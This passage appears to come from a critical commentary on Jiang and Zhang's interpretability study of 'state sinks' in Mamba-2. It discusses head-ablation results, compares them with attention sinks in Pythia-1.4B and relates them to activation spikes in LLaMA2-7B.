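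In the 2.7-billion-weight Mamba-2, Jiang and Zhang chose a second set of heads by a different rule, the highest activation, and the two sets shared only 13 of 254 heads. Silencing the first set raised the loss by 1.70 nats more than silencing a random set did, and silencing the second raised it by 2.40. They warn that finding one important group of heads therefore doesn't show that it is the only one, or that the measured property explains its importance. The same caution applies to studies that identify the cause of a spike from a single channel or layer.

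They also contrast these heads with attention sinks, which they consider replaceable, but their own control experiments make this contrast less convincing. In Pythia-1.4B, a softmax model, silencing the heads that attend to the first token raised the loss by 2.22 nats more than silencing a random set of heads, about the same difference as in Mamba-2.8B.

The state sink concerns a gate, and its step sizes are ordinary in magnitude. Jiang and Zhang compared their classification with four other measures, one of them based on outliers in the scan input. The overlap (units in both sets divided by units in either) was between 0.07 and 0.15, compared with about 0.05 expected by chance, so most units with a strong state sink do not have outlying inputs. The finding bears on the softmax explanation only by showing that a language model can learn to single out first tokens and newlines, where LLaMA2-7B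 has its spikes, without a rule that its weights must sum to 1.
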